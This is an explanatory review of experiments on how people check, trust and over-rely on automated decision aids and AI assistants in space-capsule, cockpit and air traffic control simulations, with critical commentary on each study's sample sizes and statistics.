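In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people checked. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, they had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

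One group of 14 students worked without help. Each of the other three groups had an aid that diagnosed the fault. One aid did only that, another also listed what to do, and the third carried out the whole response once the student confirmed it. To verify a diagnosis, students had to click on instruments, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare the students with an ideal operator.

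The aids were right about 18 faults in a row, and then each gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had warned the students that this could happen and told them to check every time.

| What the aid did | Average time to order the right repair | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed what to do | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
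| Also carried out the response | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The aids were still useful overall, because they raised the rate of correct diagnoses for the other faults from 91% without an aid to almost 100%.

The students still did most of their checking, looking at an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed. They checked less when it took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex, which required them to try out a control and observe the effect. Students whose aid carried out the response were the most likely to skip that step.

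Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at every reading that contradicted it. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it went at their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it looked at the readings without taking them in. Such students would appear to be checking carefully in eye-tracking data or a log of mouse clicks.

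A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this idea by stopping the simulation right after the students accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what they had seen. Eleven accepted it. Six of them had not looked at everything they needed to, and four had looked but could not correctly report what they saw. Three of those four said a nitrogen flow had been normal when it was far too low. Only one of the eleven knew about the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway.

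This supports the attention account, although 11 people are very few. The students also answered after deciding on a diagnosis, so someone who had accepted a diagnosis that implies normal flow may have remembered a normal flow even if they had noticed the low reading.

### Does a more capable aid make people check less?

Manzey and colleagues report that commission errors did not depend on how much the aid did, but their groups of 14 people were too small to detect even a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between five errors in 14 and seven in 14 extends about 36 percentage points either way. Manzey and colleagues also describe a command-and-control experiment by Rovira and colleagues that found the opposite. Wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended one specific decision.

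The effect on speed was clearer. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students accepted them about eight seconds sooner from the aid that would also do the follow-up work.

That aid may also have given the students less practice. In the last block, everyone worked without an aid again. Students who had used either of the two simpler aids kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the response did slightly worse. Their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. The evidence is weak, because the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the users of the two simpler aids into one group. But the students had used the aids for only two hours, and people who use one for years may lose more skill.

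Seeing the aid fail made a larger difference. In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. Only two of these 44 students accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the groups that worked with the aid for longest, the early failure also reduced trust. Trust slowly recovered as the aid diagnosed the next faults correctly, but these students still checked more of the necessary readings (97.4% compared with 92.0%). A trust questionnaire would have missed much of this lasting change in behaviour.

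Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The students' behaviour supports the conclusion about instructions, since so many followed the wrong diagnosis despite the warning. But the second experiment suggests that training people by letting them see the aid fail does help. It tested this only over a few hours, and with the same type of failure that people had been trained to recognise.

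Every student in these experiments had the same extra tasks, so the results show how people miss errors while busy, but not whether more work makes them miss more errors.

### Does a heavier workload reduce checking?

*The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) varied the workload directly. Thirty people managed simulated drones while an AI helped with one of their tasks by raising alerts. The AI could also explain an alert by showing the basic information behind it. Each participant worked at three levels of workload, with the AI-assisted task as either a high or a low priority.

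When workload rose, participants did worse on the AI-assisted task and relied on the AI more, especially if the task had low priority. They also verified fewer alerts, although many of the alerts were false. Similarly, US Army aviators accepted more prompts from automation when their workload was higher. Workload had no significant effect on how often participants used the explanations, so the explanations did not make up for the reduced checking.

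Alami and colleagues see the greater use of alerts as proper offloading but the drop in verification as a problem. The high rate of false alerts supports their concern, because each check of an unreliable aid is likely to catch an error. But participants who neglected a low-priority task were also following their instructions. Judging whether they neglected it too much would require knowing how much the time they saved improved their other work.

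Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, measured workload from brain activity instead. Thirty-four people wore 32-electrode caps while identifying objects in blurred images. They had six seconds to choose one of four answers, then saw the image again with an AI's answer and made a final choice. The AI was right 80% of the time on both easy and hard images. For half of the images, a heat map showed which areas had influenced the AI's answer.

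The researchers used the brain recordings to separate decisions that took little mental effort from those that took a lot. On the low-effort decisions, people relied on the AI appropriately, and person and AI together did better than either alone. On the high-effort decisions, people followed the AI's wrong advice too often, and the combination no longer outperformed the better of the two alone. The heat maps made no significant difference in either case.

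The high workload in this experiment came from the images, since participants had no other task. A very blurred image takes more effort to judge, but it also contains less information for catching the AI's mistake. People could have given it their full attention and still had good reason to defer to an AI that was right 80% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people follow more wrong advice on hard decisions, but it doesn't test whether other work makes them neglect to check the AI.

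### Help that changes with the workload

If people check less when they are overloaded, a system could try to lighten their load at those moments. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes adaptive automation as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Such a system measures the demands of the task or the state of the operator, infers whether the operator is overloaded and changes the help it gives. It then repeats the process, because the change in help has altered the workload.

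CODA, a European research project, is developing an assistant of this kind for controllers who handle aircraft en route between airports. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules. The system rates the traffic, the load of routine tasks and the controller's need for support as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). The last rating would come from sensors that measure, for example, brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. For each of the three, the system takes a weighted average of the current rating and the one it predicts for the near future. It uses the highest of these averages as its overall score.

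The score determines which of three modes the assistant works in. In Manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over a routine task, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes over the task and gives the controller a short time to veto. Keeping aircraft apart is always the controller's job.

Suppose traffic is medium now and will soon be high, and the two levels count equally. The traffic average is 2.5, which becomes the overall score if the other two averages are lower. If Proactive-Light starts at 1.8 and Proactive-Strong at 2.4 (both numbers are invented), the assistant moves up one mode at a time, provided the score stays high long enough. Separate thresholds for moving up and down keep the assistant from switching back and forth.

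The rules sensibly keep the assistant from entering Proactive-Strong when its reading of the controller is missing or unreliable, but they don't quite match the paper's description. In the paper's example, the assistant moves to Proactive-Strong when traffic and task load are high and the controller has little capacity left. The formula requires a reliable reading but not low capacity, so heavy traffic could trigger Proactive-Strong even for a controller who is clearly coping. The rules also move the assistant from Proactive-Light to Manual when the reading fails, after which heavy traffic would move it back up. Taken literally, they would make the help repeatedly disappear and return if a sensor broke during heavy traffic.

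Eight experienced controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students each attended at least one of three workshops, where they discussed Veyrié and colleagues' design and reviewed prototypes. In the last workshop, two controllers objected that five seconds was much too short for a veto and suggested 10 or 15. They also wanted to see changes of mode several minutes ahead, and warned that an assistant they had to keep checking would waste their time. The paper contains no measurements of workload, errors or response times, and refers to a separate publication for preliminary trials.

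A longer veto period might also encourage checking. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, using a similar life-support simulation, in which the most automated aid waited a fixed time for a veto before acting. People using it spent longer verifying its diagnoses than people using a less automated aid, possibly because they could not make it act sooner by confirming at once, so skipping the check saved no time. However, a controller with a dozen other aircraft to handle might still spend the 15 seconds on those.

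### A complete loop, tested on 26 novices

In *When Seconds Count*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a complete adaptive system, a virtual-reality trainer for inexperienced doctors, and tested it on people. The simulated patient's neck is swelling with blood after thyroid surgery, and the trainee must open the wound and remove the clots before the patient suffocates. Scissors are missing, forceps fall on the floor, and after one minute the patient suddenly gets worse and the time limit shrinks to three minutes in total.

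Sensors on the wrist and fingers measure heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance. The system classifies the trainee as acutely stressed when at least two of the three differ enough from a one-minute resting baseline. It also detects when the trainee takes too long over a step. It then provides a pulsing light to pace breathing, more detailed instructions, less background noise or encouragement from a virtual nurse, depending on the trainee's answers to a questionnaire about their preferences.

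The researchers randomly assigned 13 of the 26 participants to receive this help and the other 13 to receive none. Nine of those with help finished in time, compared with two of those without. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.015, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants with help also made fewer critical errors (an average of 0.31 each versus 0.77), but that difference was not statistically significant. The helped participants' bodies returned to baseline about five seconds after a stressful moment, while the others took 11 seconds. This faster recovery is hard to interpret as a sign of clearer thinking, because slow breathing directly affects the heartbeat.

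The experiment shows that help was better than no help, but not that sensing stress made the help any better. Every participant in the assisted group triggered help at about 60 seconds, when the script made the patient deteriorate, so a timer could have started the help at the same moment. To find out whether the sensors add anything, researchers would need to compare the system with one that gives the same help at fixed times. The help was also never wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether trainees under stress would have checked it.

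### A simulated operator in place of sensors

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for nuclear control rooms that estimates workload without measuring the operator's body. The system identifies a fault from plant data and maps the written procedure onto the buttons and screens the operator will need. A computer model of human thought then simulates those steps to predict how long they will take and how demanding they will be. A language model separately estimates the chance of human error in that situation. If the combined risk is low, the AI may help the operator navigate the screens. If the risk is high, the AI may only make suggestions, and the operator has to approve each action.

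Xiao and colleagues checked the predictions against a small group of graduate students who carried out reactor shutdown procedures on a simulator. The paper gives the number of students as three in one place and six in another. Only six is consistent with the reported times, which were 20 to 40 minutes per student and about three hours in total. The researchers report that the predicted times closely matched the students' mouse movements and that the students' workload questionnaires agreed with the model.

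No one in the experiment received the system's help, so whether it supports operators and restrains unsafe recommendations remains untested. Eye tracking and brain recordings are planned but have not been added. The system may also be too slow. The part that estimates the risk of error needs up to 150 seconds for a complex situation, and an operator's overload may have passed by then.

When the operator is overloaded, CODA lets the assistant do more without asking, while NuHF-Claw makes the AI ask before doing anything. Requiring approval keeps the operator formally in charge, but it adds work when they are already overloaded, and the drone experiment suggests that busy people verify less of what the AI tells them. Letting the assistant act avoids that extra work, but the operator has little time to notice its errors. CODA limits the damage by restricting the assistant to tasks where a mistake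 does little harm.

### What if the system misreads the operator?

Suppose an operator is overloaded for 50 minutes out of every 1,000, and a sensor detects 90% of those minutes but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 minutes of overload and 95 minutes when the operator was coping. About two-thirds of the interventions it triggers would be unnecessary, even though the sensor is right 90% of the time. Real sensors may do worse, at least with new users, as the webcam software for judging workload did with students it had not been trained on.

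An unnecessary intervention adds work for the operator even if the help is good, because the operator has to notice that the assistant has taken over a task, work out why and remember who is now responsible for it. If the assistant takes over often, the operator also gets less practice. One of the controllers in the CODA workshops raised this concern and recommended moderate use to preserve skills.

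If the adaptive system fails to detect a real overload, operators are no worse off than without it, unless they have come to expect its help. An operator who expects help during busy periods may take on more work or put off asking a colleague for help. This would be a form of complacency about the adaptive system itself, and none of the three projects has tested for it.

A higher threshold for intervening means fewer unnecessary interventions but more missed overloads. Combining several signals can reduce both kinds of mistake, as long as the signals go wrong for different reasons. In the virtual-reality trainer, the signals may go wrong for the same reason, because the doctors' hand movements can disturb the heart and skin sensors at the same time.

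As described, the trainer's threshold for detecting stress from heartbeat variability is also too low. Zhang, Dong and colleagues cite evidence that variability falls by about 35% under acute stress, to 65% of the baseline, but they write that the system detects stress when variability is below 35% of the baseline. If the software works as described, this signal will rarely respond to ordinary acute stress, and the system will usually need both of the other signals to agree before it helps.

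## What have cockpit simulators shown about pilots and AI advice?

Researchers set the workload and the time available in the MATB, whereas airline pilots partly control both themselves, often hours before anything goes wrong. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight experienced pilots about diversions, in which an aircraft has to land somewhere other than planned because of bad weather, a technical failure or a medical emergency. If the forecast is poor, pilots take extra fuel to give themselves more time. They also keep a second airport in mind throughout the flight and check that they could still use it, so they can decide faster if something goes wrong.

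A simulation that begins when the alarm goes off leaves out this preparation. Pilots then face more time pressure than they would on a well-planned flight, and an AI that supplies the missing facts may look more useful than it is. To include the preparation, researchers have to pay for simulator time in which little happens.

The crew's options also change while they are deciding. Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 left Crete for Hanover, but its landing gear did not fully retract, so it burned more fuel than planned. The captain could have landed at Zagreb but tried to reach Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. In flight, a recommendation can be right when it appears and wrong by the time the crew has checked it, whereas the answers in a laboratory task usually stay the same until the timer stops.

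Meanwhile, the crew has to fly the aircraft, set a new course and tell air traffic control what is happening. One interviewed pilot described getting the weather from tiny printed slips and calling up approach charts one by one.

Researchers cannot score a pilot's choice of diversion airport as easily as a missed warning light, because it can be hard to say which airport was right, even afterwards. If the landing gear won't come down, for example, the crew may need to know whether the local fire brigade can cover the runway with foam, and sensible pilots can weigh such factors differently.

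### Two recreated accidents

Researchers can get a clear right answer by recreating an accident. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Pilot Study* with 23 volunteer pilots, using Microsoft Flight Simulator with a physical yoke, pedals and throttle. Each pilot had to fly a small, fully loaded Beechcraft out of Telluride, an airport in the Colorado mountains, in 39°C heat. Hot mountain air is thin, which reduces engine power and lift. The air at the runway was as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet.

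The pilots had unlimited time to plan, then flew alone without an autopilot, each with one of two randomly assigned assistants. Eleven pilots had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, which could search a collection of aviation documents. They could choose to question it by voice or typing. The others had LISA (the Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive), which combines fixed rules with machine learning. It compares the aircraft's state with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, and gives short warnings without being asked.

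In the first scenario, the engine produced too little power. The only sign was that it turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute during take-off instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed if they abandoned the take-off.

In the second scenario, the engine worked, but the aircraft stood at the wrong end of the runway. Taking off from there would mean heading into the wind, which pilots normally want, but also uphill and towards a canyon with no way out. The safer choice was to take off in the opposite direction with the flaps up, although most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly lowered. The pilots then had to climb slowly and resist pulling the nose up, which would have made the aircraft lose speed and stall. They passed if they reached 14,500 feet in either of two attempts.

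| | Language model | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| When it gave advice | When the pilot asked | Unasked |
| What it knew about the flight | Type of aircraft and the two airports | Also live speed, position, fuel and engine readings |
| What it drew on | Manuals, flying videos, runway and airspace information | Accident and near-accident reports |
| Pilots who passed the first scenario | 0% | 80% |
| Pilots who passed the second scenario | 36% | 100% |

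Arnold and colleagues do not give the size of the LISA group. Subtracting 11 from 23 leaves 12 pilots, but 80% of 12 is not a whole number. A group of ten would fit, since eight of ten is 80%. The paper reports only the pilots who chose to fly, so the other two may have refused. If so, the results leave out pilots who made a safe decision.

If the LISA group had ten pilots, exact tests give p-values of about 0.0002 for the first scenario and 0.004 for the second. The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few pilots. But the success rate is uncertain, because eight passes out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

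### Why did the pilots with LISA do better?

The experiment cannot show which of LISA's advantages made the difference. In the first scenario, the language model had almost no chance to help because it did not receive the engine readings. A pilot would have had to notice the low engine speed during the take-off run and ask about it, and a pilot who had noticed it might not have needed to ask. The result is good evidence that an assistant that waits for questions won't help with a problem the pilot has overlooked, but much weaker evidence that LISA's knowledge of accidents matters, since a simple alarm triggered below 2,600 revolutions per minute might have worked just as well.

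Accident knowledge may have helped more in the second scenario. In one flight shown in the paper, LISA first warned the pilot about the runway, then gave reminders about the propeller, the flaps, the best climbing speed and the landing gear. The paper says the language model had access to the same documents as LISA, but its list of the model's documents doesn't include accident reports. It also doesn't say whether LISA's reports included the two accidents the researchers based the scenarios on. If they did, the test was easier for LISA than a new kind of accident would be.

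Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the language model the live readings, having it offer advice without being prompted, and adding a third group with simple alarms. Arnold and colleagues chose not to combine the two approaches, to keep the experiment simple.

The experiment shows that pilots benefit from correct warnings. The paper reports no wrong warnings from LISA, so the experiment doesn't show whether pilots would notice one.

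### How did the language model contribute to two crashes?

Only two of the 11 pilots used the language model in the second scenario, and both got wrong advice about the flaps. The model recommended lowering them slightly, which is right for most training aircraft but wrong for this one in those conditions. The correct setting was in the aircraft's 419-page handbook, which the model could search. Both pilots lost control after take-off and crashed. The model's advice matched what many pilots already assumed, so it removed a doubt that might have prevented the crashes.

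Arnold and colleagues write in their summary that the model "led directly" to the crashes, but elsewhere they say only that it contributed, which is better supported. Seven of the 11 pilots failed the scenario. If the two who consulted the model were among them, then five of the nine who never consulted it also failed. Lowering the flaps made the take-off harder, but we cannot know whether either of the two would have avoided crashing with the right setting.

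Because nine pilots did not use the model, the second scenario mostly compares LISA with having no assistant. Arnold and colleagues conclude that these pilots had lost trust in the model after the first scenario. Many did complain that its answers were too long. But a pilot struggling to climb out of a canyon may also have no time for a conversation with an assistant, even one they trust.

The pilots' ratings of the assistants, from 1 to 5, are also hard to interpret. The ratings tended to reflect how well the pilots had flown. Some pilots gave the language model a 3 or 4 because they had barely used it or did not want to offend the researchers. One inexperienced pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, crashed, and gave LISA a 1 for failing to prevent the accident.

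Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so this particular mistake might now be rare. Benchmarks such as *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which evaluates language models on aircraft emergency procedures, could help show whether it is. But even a newer model would have the same difficulty in the first scenario if it had no engine readings and could respond only when asked.

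### Choosing where to land

In Telluride, the pilots had seconds to notice a danger, whereas pilots who have to divert usually know that something is wrong and must choose among several imperfect airports. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested two ways of helping them. The first recommended airports once the emergency had begun. The second, which they call continuous support, pointed out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and left the choice to the pilot.

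They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320 with a tablet that listed nearby airports and showed the weather, runway, flight time and remaining fuel for each. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight:

- The first group had only the list.
- The second group received up to three recommended airports in an emergency.
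- The third group had continuous support. The tablet marked possible problems in yellow or red, both before and during the emergency.
- The fourth group had the coloured markings before the emergency and recommendations once it began.

The "AI" was a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It scored each airport by adding points for meeting criteria, such as a short flight time, and subtracting a larger number for missing them. Pilots could change the criteria. Although the system used no machine learning, it had so many criteria that it was hard to see why a particular airport came first.

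Every pilot faced the same three situations in the same order, thinking aloud as they decided. First, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. Then a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Finally, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the aircraft was due to land there.

The Hamburg case was based on a real event that one of the pilots described in the earlier interviews. The system recommended Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and is the usual alternative. It did not take traffic into account, and in the real event Hanover had filled up because every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table, and encouraged them to think about anything else that would matter on a real flight. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running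 out of space.

| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The rows do not all add up to eight because three pilots avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer.

Zhang and colleagues count the pilots in the middle column as over-relying on the system. Recommendations raised that number significantly compared with the list alone (p = 0.02, one-sided test). Continuous support did not raise it significantly, and the researchers conclude that this kind of support left pilots freer to think beyond the system's limits.

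The figures support the conclusion about recommendations better than the one about continuous support. An exact test comparing the two directly, six of eight pilots against four of eight, gives a p-value of about 0.6, so the study doesn't show that continuous support caused less over-reliance than recommendations. The last column is arguably a better measure of whether pilots thought beyond the system, because it leaves out those who avoided Hanover by luck. In that column, the difference between recommendations and the list alone is two against five, which could also easily be chance.

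Continuous support could also influence pilots without making a recommendation. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, which the system marked in red. Many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. One said it had made them look at Hanover. Pilots with only the list saw the same runway condition without the colour, and seven of the eight chose Berlin.

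The pilots had plenty of time to decide after Hamburg closed, and the groups took about equally long. These professionals accepted bad advice even without time pressure, though a deadline may make people accept more of it.

The heart attack case shows why the group without AI was necessary. The system recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, although four other pilots who had helped prepare the scenarios had said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. Seven of the eight pilots who had only the list also chose Casablanca. Without this comparison group, the result would have looked like massive over-reliance on the AI. Across all four groups, 14 pilots said they would generally prefer Faro, but the emergency was urgent and Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

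### Did the advice save time?

After the engine failure, pilots with AI recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds sooner than those with the list alone, those with continuous AI support 99 seconds sooner, and those with both 119 seconds sooner. The 85-second difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

In the heart attack case, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). The pilots' comments while deciding suggest a reason. Many of those with both had already used the markings during normal flight to choose Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who had only the recommendation had to start by checking it.

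Zhang and colleagues began timing when the pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode, so their figures exclude preparation time. This makes sense for an aircraft, because a minute matters much less in quiet cruise than when a passenger is dying. But continuous support moved some of the work earlier and may not have reduced the total.

Preparation was less useful when the emergency took an unexpected form. After the engine failed, pilots spent several minutes dealing with it, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to reassess their options. Before Hamburg airport closed, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they needed an airport convenient for passengers going to Hamburg.

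In interviews after the flights, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful thing was seeing so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot warned that a pilot who feels obliged to check the computer's suggestion as well as their own idea could take longer.

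The experiment put one pilot in a cockpit that normally has two. Airlines train crews to challenge each other, so a second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover, though they might also have agreed with the recommendation. The participants did not have to fly to the airport they chose, which left them more attention for the decision than they would have in the air.

### Trials that have not yet produced results

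A Stanford laboratory and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an assistant that, like Arnold and colleagues' language model, searches documents for the pilot. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach) describes the assistant, which runs on an iPad. When a warning light comes on, pilots normally look through checklists and manuals to find the cause. The assistant returns guidance from these documents within seconds, and the pilot can ask further questions. The team worked on reducing invented answers, but Beach does not report how often they still occur.

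The same laboratory had already built a related tool for the flight simulator X-Plane. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool combines manuals for the type of aircraft with live flight data and the weather. A language model with this information could in principle detect a loss of engine power that the pilot had missed, as LISA did. Neither account says whether the iPad assistant also uses live data.

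The team first used a full-motion simulator at Stanford, where it could stage chains of failures that would be too dangerous in flight. Then 24 students at the test pilot school flew two specially designed scenarios in a Learjet 25, a small business jet, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers wanted to measure workload, decision-making and how well the pilots diagnosed confusing failures.

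Having the same pilots fly with and without the assistant removes differences in skill from the comparison, which helps when there are only 24 pilots. But a pilot who has already diagnosed a fault will recognise it the second time, and if the two flights use different faults, one may be harder. Researchers usually address this by varying which fault comes first and which one comes with the assistant. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the team did this.

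In January 2026, the team was still analysing the results and planned to publish them. FlightGlobal later reported the same, and no paper with the results appears to have come out by early December 2026. The team has built a new version that talks to pilots and can process images. Since pilots in the Telluride experiment complained about long answers, it would be useful to know how long the new version's spoken answers are.

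To study similar questions, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested the Airborne Digital Assistant (AIR-DA), an assistant for airliners developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing. From 29 September to 30 October 2025, 21 commercial pilots each flew three situations in a cockpit simulator, with and without the assistant.

On the ground and during take-off, AIR-DA follows the radio conversation with air traffic control and helps the pilot keep track of instructions and clearances. During the cruise, it helps the pilot understand the situation and make decisions, and later it helps the pilot prepare for arrival and landing. The researchers tracked where pilots looked, recorded their decisions, and measured their workload and situational awareness. They also asked the pilots how much they trusted the system, and wanted to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it.

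One purpose of the assistant is to allow a single pilot to fly an airliner for part or all of a flight. There might then be no colleague to notice when the assistant is wrong, so it is important to know how pilots respond to its mistakes. DLR's description of the study does not mention any deliberately wrong advice. If there was none, the study can show whether AIR-DA makes the work easier, but not whether pilots can catch its mistakes.

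DLR's announcement contains no results. The JARVIS project, which developed AIR-DA, aimed to provide evidence of its benefits by mid-2026, according to *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website. CORDIS's list of project outputs, *Wyniki projektu*, includes a validation report for "Solution #1", which is probably AIR-DA, and a paper on lessons about human-AI teams, but it does not summarise the findings of either.

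### When should an assistant speak, and how much should it say?

The case for an assistant speaking unasked is strongest when the pilot has overlooked something and has only seconds to act. But every flight in the Telluride experiment contained a trap, so we don't know how often LISA would give a warning on a normal flight. To use invented rates, suppose that one take-off in 10,000 has a dangerous loss of power, and that a system gives a false warning on one in 500. Pilots would hear about 20 false warnings for every real one. They might learn to ignore the warnings, or abandon safe take-offs, which is risky at high speed. An assistant that speaks unasked therefore needs testing on many uneventful flights as well as on recreated accidents.

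Researchers also need to separate the timing of advice from its content. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) uses a suitable comparison, in which eight pilots worked through checklists in a virtual-reality cockpit without extra guidance, with guidance that adapted to their state, and with guidance that changed at random. If adapted guidance works better than random guidance, the reason cannot simply be that pilots had more help. But with eight pilots, the study could detect only a large difference.

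Recommending an airport is different from warning about an engine because the pilot already knows about the problem, and a recommendation that comes too early can end the search for alternatives. Several of the German pilots suggested that the system wait until they had made up their own minds. One compared it to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, so that the first officer doesn't simply agree. This resembles asking people to answer before they see the advice, which reduced over-reliance in the laboratory but took longer. Continuous support may avoid some of the delay by helping pilots form a plan before the emergency, although the evidence comes mainly from one scenario with eight pilots per group.

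People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a 100-word spoken answer takes 40 seconds. That is too long during take-off but may be acceptable an hour before landing. LISA's short reminders suited the situation, while the language model's long answers frustrated pilots.

More detailed explanations do not necessarily make pilots trust an assistant more. Ternus (2024) tested an assistant with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, giving one group more detailed explanations than the other. The groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they found the system, although in the second session the pilots given more detail were more likely to feel they had enough information to judge it. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate effect on trust. Greater trust would also be useful only if the advice was good.

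Seventeen of the 32 pilots in the diversion experiment asked what the system had taken into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach to the runway. Far fewer asked how it had reached its recommendations. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), which summarises a four-year research project, similarly concludes that trust depends partly on clear information about what an AI can and cannot do.

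For the Hamburg case, that could be as short as "traffic not included" next to the recommendation. The pilots had heard before the first flight that the system considered only what was in its table, but six of the eight who saw only recommendations still chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. A reminder during the decision might work better than a general warning beforehand, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

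## What have control room simulators shown about operators and AI advice?

An air traffic controller's main concern is traffic, which the pilots' system left out in the Hamburg case. A controller handling aircraft en route between airports may have about 20 on the radar display, and usually has to keep those at the same altitude at least five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) apart. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come closer than that unless one of them changes its path. An advisory is a proposed solution, such as a new heading for one of the aircraft.

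Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same altitude and at eight miles a minute, each 40 miles from the point where their paths cross at a right angle. They will reach it together in five minutes. If the controller turns one of them 15 degrees now so that it passes behind the other, they miss each other by 7.4 miles. A 10-degree turn leaves only 4.9 miles. If the controller waits two and a half minutes, the 15-degree turn leaves 3.7 miles, and restoring most of the original gap takes a 30-degree turn. Under this kind of time pressure, the remaining solutions become more drastic with each minute of delay, and there is no single deadline as there is in a countdown.

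Most conflicts between aircraft have several safe solutions. The controller could turn either aircraft left or right, or make one of them climb. Controllers have their own preferences, so an AI can give safe advice that a particular controller would never have chosen. Much of the research measures whether controllers accept such advice, rather than whether they would notice unsafe advice.

### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

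In the MUFASA project, Hilburn, Westin and Borst recorded how 16 air traffic controllers solved conflicts in a simulator. They later gave them disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advisories that appeared to come from automation. Some advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and others proposed a different one. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that controllers accepted their own solutions more often than the different ones, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still rejected about a quarter of their own solutions.

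Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible explanations for this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Controllers might be prejudiced against machines, they might solve the same conflict differently on different days, or the display might have hidden why the advice made sense.

To measure consistency, the researchers had each controller solve the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Ten of the 14 solved it the same way every time, and the other four did so three times out of four. But the definition of consistency was generous, since a controller could meet it in any of four ways, such as always sending the first aircraft they picked behind the other. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Seven consistently sent aircraft A behind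 aircraft B, yet when the researchers asked afterwards, nobody said they would do this, and four said they would do the opposite.

The nine trainees then received advisories based on their own style or a colleague's. They accepted 14 of 18 in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A richer display made them feel they understood the advice better but did not change how much of it they accepted.

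Researchers tested the five experienced controllers for prejudice about the source of advice by telling them that some advisories came from a controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so their decisions could hardly reveal a preference for either source. In a questionnaire, however, they rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two respondents also said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with.

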